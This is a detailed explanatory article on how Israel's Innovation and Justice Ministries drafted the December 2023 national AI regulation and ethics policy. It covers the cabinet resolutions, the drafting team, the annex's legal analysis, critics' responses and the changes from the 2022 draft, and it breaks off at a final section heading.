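# How Israel's Innovation and Justice Ministries drafted the December 2023 AI policy

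## The government mandate and the two ministries

In December 2023, Israel's Ministry of Innovation, Science and Technology (the Innovation Ministry) published the country's first national policy on the regulation and ethics of artificial intelligence (AI). It wrote the policy with the Justice Ministry's Economic Law Department, which is part of the Office of Legal Counsel and Legislative Affairs. In the non-binding policy, the two ministries advise Israel's regulators, such as those for banking or health, on whether and how to make rules for private-sector AI in their own fields. The full version is in Hebrew. The Innovation Ministry's English summary, *Israel's Policy on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), covers mainly the recommendations.

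The work began with an order from the cabinet, and the policy rests on two government resolutions, Resolution 212 of 1 August 2021 and Resolution 173 of 24 February 2023. A government resolution is a formal cabinet decision that instructs ministries, sets up committees or commits money. It is not a statute, because the Knesset, Israel's parliament, does not pass it, and a company that ignores it breaks no law. Budget decisions also remain subject to the annual budget law, according to the notes at the foot of Resolution 173, the Government of Israel's *Reinforcement of the technological leadership of the State of Israel* (2023).

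### Resolution 212

*Government Resolution No. 212* (2021) was a broad programme for Israel's high-tech industry, with AI in section 6. The reasons it gives for dealing with AI are economic and strategic, and do not include protecting people from harm by AI. They are the industry's technological lead, the country's technological and security soundness, growth, productivity and a more efficient public sector.

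The cabinet put the innovation minister in charge of government AI policy on regulation, information and data, ethics, civilian international cooperation, and adoption in the civilian public sector. It also required the minister to draw up a national plan, "taking into account legal and ethical principles accepted in the world". The cabinet cited as an example the AI principles set in 2019 by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy democracies.

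The drafters started from the OECD recommendation on AI. They explained its appeal in the first version of the policy, *מדיניות רגולציה ואתיקה בתחום הבינה המלאכותית בישראל* (2022), or "Policy on Regulation and Ethics in the Field of Artificial Intelligence in Israel", which Israel's Ministry of Innovation, Science and Technology published for public comment. The recommendation was the first statement of general AI principles by a leading intergovernmental organisation. It is not binding, but every OECD member adopted it, and the G20 group of large economies drew on it for its own principles. The United States and the European Union's members had both agreed to it, although they regulate technology very differently. Israel had also followed the negotiations closely, and its National Security Council, a staff body in the Prime Minister's Office, had helped put together the country's positions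 for them.

The cabinet ordered an interministerial team, led by the Innovation Ministry's director general, to do the detailed work. The cabinet named as members the Prime Minister's Office, the defence and finance ministries and the Innovation Authority, the state agency that supports industrial research and development, and left the list open with an "etc." The team had 180 days to submit recommendations, which gave it until the end of January 2022, counting from the day of the decision. The minister at the time, Orit Farkash-Hacohen, launched a national AI programme in July 2022 and released the draft policy on 30 October 2022, nine months after the deadline.

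The cabinet's mandate left the Defence Ministry's powers untouched, so the innovation minister's remit was entirely civilian. The mandate also required the team to work with the National Digital Directorate, which is in charge of the state's own digital services, on AI in government offices. The 2023 policy deals only with the private sector, and the government has been developing its rules for public-sector AI separately.

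### Why a technology ministry needed economic lawyers

The Innovation Ministry promotes science and industry, largely through funding and programmes. It does not supervise banks, insurers, hospitals or carmakers. A policy on regulating AI therefore deals mostly with powers that other bodies hold, under laws that other ministries administer.

The Office of Legal Counsel and Legislative Affairs advises the whole government on law and works on its bills, and its Economic Law Department handles the commercial side of that work. The cabinet did not name the Justice Ministry to the team in 2021, but the ministry's lawyers worked on the policy at Farkash-Hacohen's request. She thanked Meir Levin, the deputy attorney general for economic law, for committing his department to the joint work.

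The lawyers' contribution is clearest in the professional annex, the long study attached to the 2022 draft. The annex starts from the position that existing Israeli law already applies to AI, and that much of the task is working out how. For example, Israeli law generally does not require a contract to take a particular form, so computers can be used to conclude one. Software that reaches agreements by itself is a harder case, because it raises the question of whether its operator intended the deal. The annex leans towards attributing the intention to the operator, who chose to build the system into the business. An earlier Justice Ministry committee on electronic commerce had debated a rule for such "electronic agents", but the resulting bill did not include it.

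They treated other fields the same way. A central question in negligence is whether a system's builder could and should have foreseen the damage. Under the 1981 privacy law, a firm that collected personal data for one purpose generally needs fresh consent or another legal basis to use it for a different one, which is directly relevant to training AI models. A law from 2000 against discrimination in products and services may apply to a business whose algorithm unfairly turns customers away, but only for the activities the law lists. The authors offered these examples as illustrations and did not claim to settle any open legal question.

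Old rules can also block new technology, often by accident. A regulation may require a driver to keep their hands on the wheel, a bank customer to open an account in person, or a qualified professional to make a diagnosis. Someone has to find such rules and judge whether the reason for them still holds. The annex also has a test for new rules, drawn from accepted regulatory practice and a 2021 statute on the principles of regulation. Intervention is justified mainly where a market fails, or where basic rights or public interests are at risk and the market does not protect them adequately. Even then, the regulator has to weigh the cost of intervening against the cost of the harm. The annex's third argument is that a clear policy could provide useful certainty even before any regulator writes a rule, because developers may hold back a product for fear of a future ban and the public may avoid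 a product it does not trust.

In June 2021, less than seven weeks before Resolution 212, the department had already joined the Innovation Authority in asking the public which rules were obstructing AI and how it might be regulated. The same year it commissioned a review of AI in financial services, which researchers from Tel Aviv University delivered in 2022. They recommended specific rules for AI in finance, consistent across the financial regulators but separate from those for other industries. The two ministries then took a similar approach for the economy as a whole.

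In the ministries' announcement of the final policy, which Hayadan carried under the title *Israel adopts international principles for innovation and responsible use of artificial intelligence*, Levin said that legal and regulatory tools had to fit a reality in which algorithms perform "human" actions. He also wanted to move gradually and in line with other countries, so that Israeli rules would not keep products from the public or hold back local industry. The Justice Ministry thus shared the Innovation Ministry's worry about regulating too much.

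The two ministries framed their choices in terms that run through both versions of the policy:

- Horizontal legislation is one law that covers AI across all sectors, like the European Union's AI Act, which was still a draft when the Israeli drafters were writing.
- Sectoral regulation consists of rules made by the existing regulator of each field, such as banking, health or transport.
- Soft regulation means non-binding tools, among them ethical principles, voluntary standards and self-regulation by industry.

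The ministries preferred sectoral and soft regulation, and advised against horizontal legislation for the time being.

### Earlier plans and their budgets

Much of the thinking behind these choices predated Resolution 212. In 2018 the prime minister launched the National Initiative for Secured Intelligent Systems to produce a national AI plan. Its two heads and its coordinator described it in *Harnessing Innovation* (Ben-Israel, Matania and Friedman, 2020), an article for a Council of Europe committee. They counted 15 working groups and hundreds of volunteer experts from universities, industry and government.

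One of the groups, led by the information scientist Karine Nahon, dealt with ethics and regulation and reported in November 2019. It wanted companies to adopt ethical principles, and it built a tool to help decision-makers find ethical problems in AI systems. It recommended a mechanism for coordinating ministries so that policy would be uniform and clear. It also asked the government to consider controlled regulatory environments, in which firms can try out a technology under supervision. According to Ben-Israel and colleagues, the proposals would base the regulatory approach on an activity's level of risk.

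All of these ideas reappear in the 2022 draft, which cites the Nahon report. One member of the group, the lawyer Amit Ashkenazi, later helped write the draft. The drafters mostly adapted an existing approach to Israeli law and turned it into advice for regulators.

The mandate's other main source was the TELEM forum, a voluntary arrangement through which the Innovation Ministry, the Finance Ministry, the Innovation Authority, the defence research directorate and the funding committee for higher education pool money for large research infrastructure. In 2020 TELEM appointed a committee on AI and data science under the technologist Orna Berry. The State Comptroller of Israel (2024) summarises the committee's brief as human capital, physical infrastructure, access to databases and the transfer of knowledge from universities to industry. Regulation was therefore a side issue, but the committee's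 December 2020 report called for a regulatory environment that would enable and encourage AI. The cabinet took up this recommendation in Resolution 212 and made the Innovation Ministry responsible for it.

The cabinet approved much less money than either group had recommended. The National Initiative had proposed 10 billion shekels (NIS) over five years, and the TELEM committee about NIS 5.2 billion, according to *בינה מלאכותית יוצרת* ("Generative Artificial Intelligence"), a briefing by the Knesset's research centre for its science committee (Goldschmidt, 2023). Resolution 212 provided up to NIS 550 million for 2021 to 2023, and Resolution 173 up to NIS 500 million more for 2023 to 2026. Together that is about a fifth of the TELEM figure and a tenth of the National Initiative's. People who had helped plan the National Initiative told Goldschmidt that a programme of this size would hurt Israel's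 chances of becoming a leading force in AI, as it had become in cybersecurity. The second phase also started late. The Israel Innovation Authority (2024) announced its launch only in September 2024, with an end date of 2027.

These sums are a poor guide to the resources the policy's drafters had, because they cover researchers, a national supercomputing centre and language processing in Hebrew and Arabic, among other things, and the resolutions set no separate amount for regulation. But a gap this large suggests some caution about any part of the plan that needed new staff or a new institution. The Israel Tech Policy Institute argues in *Israel's New AI Policy* that a flexible, non-binding framework like this one takes considerable effort to put into practice, because somebody has to build up the expertise and help regulators use it.

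The earlier plans also differed over who should be in charge. The National Initiative proposed a dedicated national directorate in the Prime Minister's Office, while the TELEM committee preferred to use existing bodies. Resolution 212 was closer to the TELEM model, which is why a policy on regulation began in a ministry for science and technology.

### What Resolution 173 added

By February 2023 Israel had a new government and a new innovation minister, Ofir Akunis. The public had already been able to comment on the 2022 draft, and the final text followed in December 2023. In section 3 of Resolution 173, the cabinet noted the minister's announcement that the interministerial team had finished its work. It then directed the Innovation Ministry to set up a government knowledge and coordination centre for AI, covering the subjects that Resolution 212 had assigned to the minister.

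This gave cabinet backing to one of the draft's main proposals, an advisory body to help regulators and keep their rules consistent. The cabinet did not adopt the draft's principles, and the resolution does not instruct regulators to follow them. Section 3 also had no budget. The NIS 500 million was for the AI programme in section 1, which the cabinet divided between research, support for industry and AI projects in the civilian public sector.

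The resolution also formalised the two ministries' partnership, which had begun with a minister's request. The cabinet told the Innovation Ministry to establish the centre with the Justice Ministry's Economic Law Department, which would advise on legal questions. The department was also to help set the criteria for choosing public-sector AI projects, take part in international cooperation on AI, and work on a fund for regulatory experiments.

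A later government proposal would amend section 3 to move the planned centre from the Innovation Ministry to the Prime Minister's Office, CTech reported in *Prime Minister's Office seeks control over public sector AI*. The National Initiative had originally wanted the Prime Minister's Office to manage AI.

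## The drafting team and the experts it consulted

The 2022 draft names 29 people who worked on it or helped, not counting the minister. Most were lawyers, and the draft lists all but one of them as working in government. The names come from that draft because the English summary of the 2023 policy credits only the two ministries.

### How the ministries divided the work

Staff of the two ministries researched and wrote the policy after meetings of the interministerial team on regulation and ethics, which was set up under Resolution 212. By March 2022 the government had several teams working towards a national AI strategy, on subjects such as ethics, data privacy and AI in government offices, according to The Jerusalem Post's *How is Israel's government shaping the global future of artificial intelligence?* In the 2022 draft, Israel's Ministry of Innovation, Science and Technology listed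 the regulation and ethics team's discussions as a source for the recommendations on regulation, along with the 2021 statute on the principles of regulation, the policies of leading countries, and earlier work within the Israeli government.

Two ministries therefore wrote the policy after consulting others, which probably made the text more coherent than if a committee had written it. But the acknowledgements do not mention any of the sectoral regulators that would have to apply the advice, such as bank and insurance supervisors, although some of the people thanked may have come from those bodies.

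The two ministries shared the work. Farkash-Hacohen commissioned the policy, and Levin directed the drafting with Hila Haddad-Chmelnik, the Innovation Ministry's director general. Haddad-Chmelnik's deputy, Tom Dan, coordinated the document with Yosef Gedaliahu, a lawyer in the Economic Law Department. Two more senior lawyers followed the work closely: Dani Horin, the Innovation Ministry's acting legal adviser, and Yuval Roitman, who headed the Economic Law Department's regulation group. Gaya Harari Heit, from the minister's office, passed on the points the minister wanted to stress. The ministries also thanked Gal Koren of the Economic Law Department for his work.

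Amit Ashkenazi belonged to neither ministry. He had been the legal adviser of the National Cyber Directorate, the state's civilian cyber-defence agency, but left that post before the draft came out. According to the acknowledgements, he played a central part in the writing, while the minister thanks him in the covering letter for "significant help" with it. Neither passage identifies the chapters he wrote, but he is the only person the acknowledgements name as a writer rather than a coordinator or adviser.

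Farkash-Hacohen published the draft's short list of principles, with explanatory notes, in her own name and said she intended to adopt them. Her officials wrote the professional annex, which contains nearly all the reasoning. This division of authorship may have helped the work survive a change of government. When her successor, Ofir Akunis, announced the final policy in December 2023, he said he was adopting the document's conclusions after comprehensive staff work, Hayadan reported.

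### Lawyers, technologists and outsiders

After the nine officials above, the acknowledgements list twenty more people as partners from the Office of Legal Counsel and Legislative Affairs and from elsewhere in government. Sixteen have the Hebrew title for an advocate, and the other four are listed as Mr or Ms. Six of the nine officials with named roles are also advocates, so 22 of the 29 people are lawyers.

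Titles are a rough guide to expertise, since one of the four people without a legal title could be an engineer and several of the lawyers specialised in technology. Cedric Sabbah was the Justice Ministry's director of emerging technologies, and Tal Werner-Kling was its senior director of international technology law, according to The Jerusalem Post. The annex cites an article by Tamar Kalhora on the electronic-commerce bill. The draft gives no office for most of the others, so we can't fully break the list down by department. Still, it identifies nobody as a computer scientist or engineer, and lawyers outnumber the others by enough that they almost certainly framed the analysis.

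The annex's contents also reflect the lawyers' large role in drafting it. Its questions about liability for driverless cars came from a call for comments by the civil-law department of the same legal office, and much of its advice on privacy came from the Privacy Protection Authority, another Justice Ministry body. In the 2023 announcement, Levin also thanked the office's other departments. The annex names both ministries as its authors, but the Israel Tech Policy Institute attributes it to the Justice Ministry alone, which is understandable because lawyers wrote most of it.

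Israel's Ministry of Innovation, Science and Technology says in its English summary that the 2023 policy is based on extensive consultations with government departments, the Innovation Authority, civil society organisations, academia and companies. The draft's acknowledgements confirm that government departments were consulted, but they do not identify anyone as coming from a university, a company or a civil society group.

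The two accounts are compatible if the consultations came mostly after the drafting. Farkash-Hacohen invited industry, academics and civil society to comment when she published the draft, and the summary describes the draft as the basis for public consultations. Officials wrote the draft, but they had already drawn on outside work, including the report of Karine Nahon's ethics group and the Tel Aviv University study of AI in finance. The annex has more than 230 footnotes, many of them to academic articles. The summary gives no names or numbers for the consultations, so it is hard to say how much outsiders changed the draft.

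### The annex's method

Amir Cahane, who reviewed the draft on the AI Laws blog, called it a lengthy and comprehensive primer on AI and its regulation. The annex has six parts, which cover background, existing Israeli law, foreign and international models, seven challenges, possible responses to them, and recommendations.

The background chapter defines AI, the subject of the annex. The drafters noted that some definitions describe the technology, such as machine learning, while others compare a machine's behaviour with human thought. Their definition combines both approaches and covers developments in information technology and data science that let a computer make decisions, produce predictions or carry out actions with a high degree of independence, in a way that imitates human intelligence or can replace it.

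For the chapter on Israeli law, the drafters borrowed a method from the attorney general's 2019 directive on moving legal procedures from paper to computers. A lawyer following the directive identifies the purposes of the existing rule, looks for risks that the digital version would create, and addresses them through technical measures, procedures or law. The drafters thought this approach would suit AI too. They expected existing law, suitably interpreted, to resolve a large part of the problems, and some of the rest to require new rules.

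Driverless cars were their main example of where interpretation was not enough. In March 2022 the Knesset amended the traffic ordinance to allow trials of these cars on public roads. The amendment puts the main requirements in the statute, the details in a schedule or regulations, and the specific conditions in each operator's permit.

For the foreign models, the drafters compared how detailed each country's principles were and whether they had the force of law. Besides the OECD's recommendation, they described four approaches:

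- The European Union's draft AI Act was highly detailed. It sorted AI systems into four levels of risk, from those it would ban to those on which it would place no duties.
- The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states, was preparing a treaty on AI. Its expert committee had recommended binding rules in proportion to the risk.
- In the United States, a 2020 White House memorandum told federal agencies to avoid needless barriers to AI. They were to compare the risk of using a system with the risk of doing without it.
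- The United Kingdom's draft policy of July 2022 proposed a few principles for all sectors, without a new law. Each existing regulator would work out what they meant in its own field.

The Israeli recommendations are closest to the British ones. Both rely on existing regulators and common principles that draw on the OECD's, rather than on legislation covering all sectors. The drafters also reported the weaknesses that the British government had found in this approach, including overlaps between regulators and gaps between their powers. To address these, they recommended the coordination centre and a forum where regulators could discuss shared problems.

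Some of the people thanked brought first-hand knowledge of these models to the comparison. Sabbah told The Jerusalem Post that the Justice Ministry had been very much part of the work on the OECD recommendation. Israel was also an observer on the Council of Europe committee, so it could propose wording but not vote. Werner-Kling saw this as a rare chance to shape rules before they were set, since in most fields a country can only join on existing terms or accept the consequences of staying out. These officials also had a position to defend, because their task abroad was to keep international standards from unduly hampering Israeli companies.

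The fourth part is the longest, at about a third of the annex. Its seven challenges are discrimination, human involvement, explainability, disclosure (telling people that they are dealing with AI), reliability and safety, accountability, and privacy. The drafters usually began with an example and then set out arguments on both sides. For human involvement, they listed four advantages and seven problems. A person can catch a system's mistakes, for instance, but people tend to accept a computer's recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it. The human reviewer may also take the blame for a faulty system.

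The fifth part offers possible responses to the same seven challenges. The drafters were careful not to present these responses as demands. They described the survey of challenges as partial and preliminary, and said it did not call for immediate action by regulators beyond getting to know the field.

This analysis is in some tension with the recommendation for sectoral regulation. The annex organises its problems by type, and most of them arise in many sectors. The drafters wrote that the question of human involvement is relevant to almost every use of AI. That could support horizontal legislation, or at least common minimum duties. But they argued that the stakes differ so much between uses that a uniform rule would be too strict for some and too weak for others. This is a reasonable argument against detailed uniform rules, but it is weaker against a general law that varies its duties by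 risk, as the European draft did.

### One challenge from start to finish

The drafters defined explainability as the ability to present, in a form that people can understand, how a system works or why it reached a decision. They gave the example of a bank loan. A simple program might approve a loan if the applicant has no other loans, asks to borrow no more than a month's salary and has at least NIS 10,000 of their own. Anyone can follow those rules. But a neural network builds its own rules from large amounts of data, and even its designers may be unable to say why it rejected an applicant.

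Existing law gives people reasons to want an explanation. A 1981 law on banking services bars banks from refusing credit unreasonably, but a customer will struggle to show that a bank has done so without knowing its grounds. Someone who suspects illegal discrimination faces the same problem. The Privacy Protection Authority took the view that an organisation asking for consent should describe how its automated system works, where this matters to the consent and is legally, technically and commercially possible.

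The foreign models set out principles but no common threshold for applying them. The OECD and the United Kingdom both included transparency, and the Council of Europe committee listed explainability among the subjects for its treaty. The American memorandum made the extent of disclosure depend on the context, the possible harm, the state of the technology and the expected benefits. The Israeli draft adopted similar qualifications.

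The chapter on the challenge itself opens with a Dutch scandal. From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used an AI system to look for fraud in childcare benefit claims. Over six years it wrongly accused about 26,000 applicants, some of whom had to repay tens of thousands of euros. Officials made the final decisions, but they saw the system's prediction without reasons, so they mostly followed it and could not tell applicants why they were suspected. The drafters were writing about the private sector and used this public-sector case only as an illustration.

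They found that explanations make errors easier to spot, help people who use a system to learn from it, and allow customers, regulators and courts to enforce the law. A person who knows why a lender refused them can also change their behaviour before applying again. But a strict requirement to provide explanations could rule out the most accurate models, and the cost would fall hardest on small companies. Developers might also have to reveal trade secrets. Seven months before the draft came out, Sabbah had told The Jerusalem Post that companies might have to disclose "the secret sauce". The annex is more measured, noting that a company can often describe the main considerations behind a decision without publishing its code.

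The drafters proposed varying the requirement to explain with the circumstances. The case for an explanation is stronger when a system decides on a loan or a job than when it recommends a video, and stronger in closely supervised fields such as health, banking and insurance. The options they set out ranged from requiring every user of an algorithm to publish an assessment of its effects to giving only the person affected a right to an explanation, perhaps only for a lawsuit or after losing an essential service. They also pointed out that companies often want explanations for their own purposes. A bank, for example, has good reason to find out why its software is rejecting sound borrowers. But it may have no reason to tell the borrowers, and the drafters thought regulation might be necessary in such cases.

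In the 2022 draft, they turned the analysis into a principle instead of choosing a point on this range. Under it, people who develop or use AI should take into account the need to explain its decisions, considering how much the AI affects people and what is technically possible. The principle creates no right to an explanation, and each regulator would have to decide whether its own field needs one.

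## From the 2022 draft to the 2023 text

Orit Farkash-Hacohen opened the public hearing on 30 October 2022, two days before the general election that brought a new coalition to power. She asked for comments on her principles and the professional annex. No Israeli government had consulted the public on AI principles before. The draft white paper is dated 30 October, and researchers who responded to it cited that date. In its English summary of the final policy, Israel's Ministry of Innovation, Science and Technology dates the draft to 17 November 2022 and does not explain the difference.

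### What the draft proposed

Farkash-Hacohen's starting point was that the government should not regulate AI through horizontal legislation at this stage. In the draft, Israel's Ministry of Innovation, Science and Technology allowed that this might change as the field developed. Until then, six principles would guide regulators:

- Each sector's regulator decides whether its field needs rules, based on a concrete need and in line with a uniform government policy.
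- Israeli rules match those of leading countries and international organisations as far as possible.
- The rules fit the risk of the technology and of the particular use.
- Regulators consider soft tools, such as voluntary standards and self-regulation.
- Rules develop in stages, with the help of pilots and regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials of new products).
- Regulators consult industry, academics, civil society and others whom the rules will affect.

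A separate set of six ethical principles covers the development and use of AI itself. They are growth and Israeli leadership in innovation; respect for basic rights and public interests; equality; transparency and explainability; reliability, security and safety; and accountability. The OECD has five such principles, and the Israeli drafters gave equality its own principle and added national leadership to the one on growth. The Israel Tech Policy Institute observed that some of the Israeli principles, particularly the one on growth, are closer to policy goals than to ethics.

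As practical steps, the draft proposed the coordination centre, a forum for regulators, another forum for industry, academia and the public, and an active role in international bodies. It also set out two tasks that involved regulators more directly. The first was for each regulator to map how the firms it supervises use AI. The idea came from early talks between the interministerial team and various regulators, and the drafters stressed that it was not a call to intervene. The second involved a voluntary risk-management tool with common criteria for sorting AI systems, though each regulator would still decide how much risk justified intervention.

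### Why the ministries put off a law

The drafters accepted much of the case for horizontal legislation, since many of AI's problems cross sectors and separate rules can conflict. But they thought a law could be out of date by the time it passed, or would be tied to the technology of the year it was written. It would also need special provisions for so many uses that much of the sectoral work would remain. They also wanted to know more about AI before regulating it. The Tel Aviv University study of AI in finance had likewise found that the drawbacks of uniform principles outweighed the benefits "at this stage".

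The ministries gave much the same reasons a year later. According to Ravia and Hammer's *Israel Publishes AI Regulatory Policy Document* (2023), the Hebrew final text lists the diversity of uses, the limited understanding of AI's implications and the pace of change. The Israel Tech Policy Institute pointed to a more practical reason, that Israeli governments find it hard to pass innovative legislation quickly. Governments had been amending the privacy law in narrow steps since 2011.

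The most detailed objections came from the Israel Democracy Institute, a research organisation in Jerusalem. On 24 December 2022 Tehilla Shwartz Altshuler, Gadi Perl, Amir Cahane and Ori Freiman sent an opinion to Dani Horin and Yuval Roitman, two of the lawyers who had followed the drafting. They praised the annex as a thorough survey, but thought soft regulation should prepare the way for a law, not replace one.

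They wanted to keep sectoral rules and add a horizontal law, which could require chatbots to identify themselves and companies to disclose that AI had produced an image or a text. Sectoral rules would handle more specific problems, as New York City's did by requiring independent bias audits of hiring software. They also thought the drafters' argument from uncertainty was weakening, because companies were already selling systems that generated text and images.

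Cahane had also written a commentary on the draft, in which he agreed that it was too early for an Israeli AI act. But he complained that the ministries were doing nothing to prepare for one, although the European Union had published the first draft of its own act before the Israeli work began. The two sides therefore disagreed mostly about what the government should do before legislating and how long it should wait.

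### Goodwill, red lines and sandboxes

The institute's researchers argued that voluntary rules work only as long as they suit the companies that adopt them. The principle on safety fits companies' commercial interests, since few want to sell an unreliable product, but the principle on equality may not. For example, a credit-scoring company whose product is a black box might use it to discriminate between customers on forbidden grounds, and outsiders would find this hard to detect.

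The drafters had used nearly the same example to support self-regulation. They assumed that developers of credit-decision software want to keep it from discriminating so that lenders will use it. The researchers have the better argument on this point. The drafters' assumption seems too optimistic, because the bias may not hurt the lender and the rejected applicant is not the developer's customer.

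But the drafters also expected the threat of state regulation to give firms a reason to behave, and they recommended self-regulation mainly where the risks are limited and the regulator trusts the industry. They warned that self-regulation might protect rights poorly, and that large firms could write standards that keep out smaller rivals. The researchers replied that firms differ too much for voluntary restraint to hold. Companies such as Microsoft and IBM had stepped back from facial recognition for the police in 2020, while Clearview AI, a smaller company that depended on the technology, kept selling it. Journalists later found that police in at least 24 countries had used its software.

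The researchers also wanted the law to prohibit some uses of AI outright. They recommended adopting at least the bans in the European draft, including those on real-time biometric identification for law enforcement and on social scoring, in which public authorities rate people's trustworthiness from their behaviour. They would allow exceptions only for national security. They said a ban could also be temporary, and gave the example of software meant to recognise emotions, whose scientific basis is in doubt.

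The drafters described the European bans but did not propose any of their own, because they wanted rules to fit specific uses. They did list four basic options for a regulator facing a new technology: blocking it, letting it in freely, applying existing rules, or writing new ones. A bank or health regulator could therefore prohibit a product if its legal powers allowed it. But a shop that uses emotion-recognition software on its customers may not have a sectoral regulator, which makes bans one of the hardest problems for a purely sectoral policy.

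The researchers' narrower objection was about sandboxes. Firms join a sandbox to have binding rules relaxed, so the researchers expected little interest where no such rules exist. The drafters' partial answer was what they called a "reverse sandbox", in which the regulator of an unregulated market could offer firms a trial with extra conditions and, in return, hold off from imposing rigid rules. A firm would accept only if it believed such rules were otherwise coming, so this answer largely concedes the researchers' point. In banking or medicine, however, regulators already have many rules to relax, and ordinary sandboxes could work well without a new law.

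### Foreign rules and the state's own systems

Both sides appealed to foreign practice. The drafters pointed out that Israel is a small market, so foreign companies might not bring their products there if they had to meet unusual local requirements. Israeli companies sell mostly abroad and benefit when the rules at home resemble those abroad.

The researchers were more worried about products meant for Israelis. Exporters have to meet foreign standards anyway, but a system that a company tests or sells only in Israel would face weaker ones. They feared that Israel would become a "back yard" where companies develop and test what other countries prohibit. They cited as a precedent a 2022 study by Yom-Tov and Ofran that linked new privacy laws in the European Union and California to clinical trials moving to countries with weaker data protection. The study found only an association, and clinical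 trials differ from AI development, but AI companies could plausibly have a similar incentive.

The principle of following other countries could not settle this dispute because the leading countries disagreed. The drafters anticipated this and wrote that Israel would have to weigh the approaches and choose between them in such cases, including on framework legislation.

The researchers also thought it was a mistake to leave out the public sector. Government bodies can use AI in tax, welfare and law enforcement, where an error may directly affect a person's rights. The public and private sectors are hard to separate in practice, since officials buy products that companies first developed for private customers, and the standards in government tenders influence what companies build. Cahane added that private firms could develop tools that public authorities later deploy, including the kinds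 the European draft would ban.

The drafters did not argue at length for limiting the policy to the private sector. The ministry later explained that the public sector would need adaptations beyond the policy's scope. The government is working separately on public-sector rules, but these will prevent a gap only if they are issued and are consistent with the private-sector rules.

The institute's researchers also objected to the Innovation Ministry's role because the ministry's purpose is to help industry advance. They wanted the Justice Ministry to take over work on a framework law. In the meantime, they asked for a timetable for updating the laws on copyright, privacy, evidence and government procurement. The drafters had less freedom to change which ministry led the work, because the cabinet had given the innovation minister the lead in Resolution 212.

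### Who would keep the regulators consistent

The Tachlith Institute, an Israeli policy research body, and the Federmann Cyber Security Research Center at the Hebrew University sent a joint response, written by Elad Gil and Tal Mimran. Gil and Mimran accepted the decision against a horizontal law, which they thought would cost local industry too much, but doubted that the alternative would produce a uniform policy. They described the regulatory principles as an "eclectic menu" from which each regulator would choose differently, and expected conflicting rules in some areas and no rules in others. They were especially concerned about general-purpose AI, which belongs to no single sector.

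They proposed a national regulator with binding powers over sectoral regulators. It would set policy for uses of AI that cross sectors, issue guidance on how to interpret the law, and reconsider regulators' policy decisions when someone complained of harm. They modelled it on a 2018 draft law on cyber defence, which would have given the National Cyber Directorate a similar position.

The ministries also wanted every regulator to use the same method, taken from a 2021 article by the legal scholars Crootof and Ard. If a clinic installs an AI system to analyse medical images, for example, the regulator first asks whether existing rules cover the system, whether applying them would serve their purpose, and whether the responsible bodies have the expertise and authority to decide. While information is missing, it chooses between a permissive and a restrictive starting position. It then extends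 the old law, writes new rules or creates a new regulatory regime.

The drafters relied instead on the coordination centre and the regulators' forum, and left decisions to the bodies that know each field. This arrangement is weak when two regulators both refuse to give way, because an adviser cannot settle their dispute. But a national regulator with binding powers would probably have needed its own statute, with the delays that the ministries hoped to avoid.

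Gil and Mimran generally supported soft regulation, with one exception. They wanted earlier, binding accountability for AI systems with an immediate and significant effect on basic rights, particularly if later rules might come too late. The drafters had described the same dilemma. A technology is easiest to regulate when it is new, but its harms are often not visible then, and by the time they are, the market may have settled around it.

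The drafters concluded that regulators should prefer instruments they can change quickly, such as regulations and procedures, over primary legislation. Gil and Mimran drew a different lesson from social media, where American law had given platforms broad immunity for what their users posted, and governments that later tried to regulate them faced a large and powerful industry. The drafters' approach is reasonable if regulators act once the evidence is available, but it doesn't require them to act.

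These responses come from a small, overlapping group, so they are weak evidence of what companies or rights groups told the ministries. Cahane wrote one commentary and co-signed the Israel Democracy Institute's opinion, and the Federmann Center is listed as an affiliation on both that opinion and the Tachlith response.

### What changed by December 2023

Ofir Akunis, the new minister, endorsed the final text on 13 December 2023, according to *Proactive caution*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP. The change of government had little visible effect on the policy's structure. The final text keeps all seven recommendations, though mapping now comes before the forums. It also keeps the six regulatory principles, with the order of soft tools and gradual development switched.

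The critics did not get their main requests. The final policy has no horizontal law, no national regulator with binding powers and no rules for the public sector, and the English summary lists no prohibited uses. The law firm AYR nevertheless told its clients, in AYR's *A final version has been published of the Israeli Government's document* (2023), that the ministries had made "concrete and important additions". The clearest differences between the draft and the English summary are these:

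| Subject | 2022 draft | English summary of the 2023 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal legislation | Not at this stage, but the policy may change as the field develops | Sectoral rules preferred, with periodic review of the need for a horizontal law, including for problems common to several sectors |
| Transparency | Developers and users take into account the need to inform people and to explain decisions | Where possible and appropriate, people learn that they are dealing with AI or that it is involved in a decision about them, and receive an understandable explanation |
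| Coordination centre | Advice, information and coordination | The same, plus monitoring of the policy's implementation and a steering committee |
| Mapping of AI uses | A task for regulators | An immediate task for regulators, with the centre's help |
| Foundation models | No recommendation | Future work on foundation models (large models that serve many purposes) and frontier AI |

Small differences in wording between the draft and the summary mean little, because the summary is much shorter and in another language. For example, the draft's safety principle requires that AI systems pose no unreasonable safety risk. The summary omits that phrase, but the ministries' announcement of the final policy, as carried by Hayadan, includes it. The summary also does not attribute any change to a comment, so the links below between comments and changes are guesses based on timing and content.

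The new transparency principle looks like the largest change, since it describes what people should receive, not just what developers should consider. The Israel Democracy Institute's researchers had asked that people know when they are talking to a chatbot, but the draft's annex already advised developers and users, as a general rule, to tell people when they are interacting with AI or affected by it. The ministries may simply have moved this advice into the principle. They also named intellectual property as a reason to limit explanations, which none of these researchers had requested.

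The drafters had already wanted the regulators' forum to re-examine the policy regularly. The 2023 text adds that this review should specifically cover horizontal legislation and the problems that sectors share. This change best fits the comments, because all of the critics had raised the risk of leaving such legislation, or the shared problems, unaddressed. Still, the drafters had themselves named shared problems as the main argument for a horizontal law, so they could have added the clause unprompted.

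The steering committee is a weaker match for what Gil and Mimran wanted. A senior Innovation Ministry official would chair it, with members from the justice and finance ministries, the Regulatory Authority, the Privacy Protection Authority, the National Digital Agency and the Innovation Authority. It would provide some of the coordination they wanted by giving more of the government a say in the centre's work, but it would oversee the centre and not the regulators. Resolution 173 also already required the centre, so officials had to decide how to run it in any case.

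Gil and Mimran had warned about general-purpose AI, and the Israel Democracy Institute's researchers had mentioned systems that generate text and images. But the ministries would have had good reason to add foundation models to the policy even if nobody had commented on the draft. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, a month after the draft came out, and by June 2023 Goldschmidt was describing generative AI as a catalyst for the lively public debate in Israel.

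## Guidance rather than law

### Adoption by one minister

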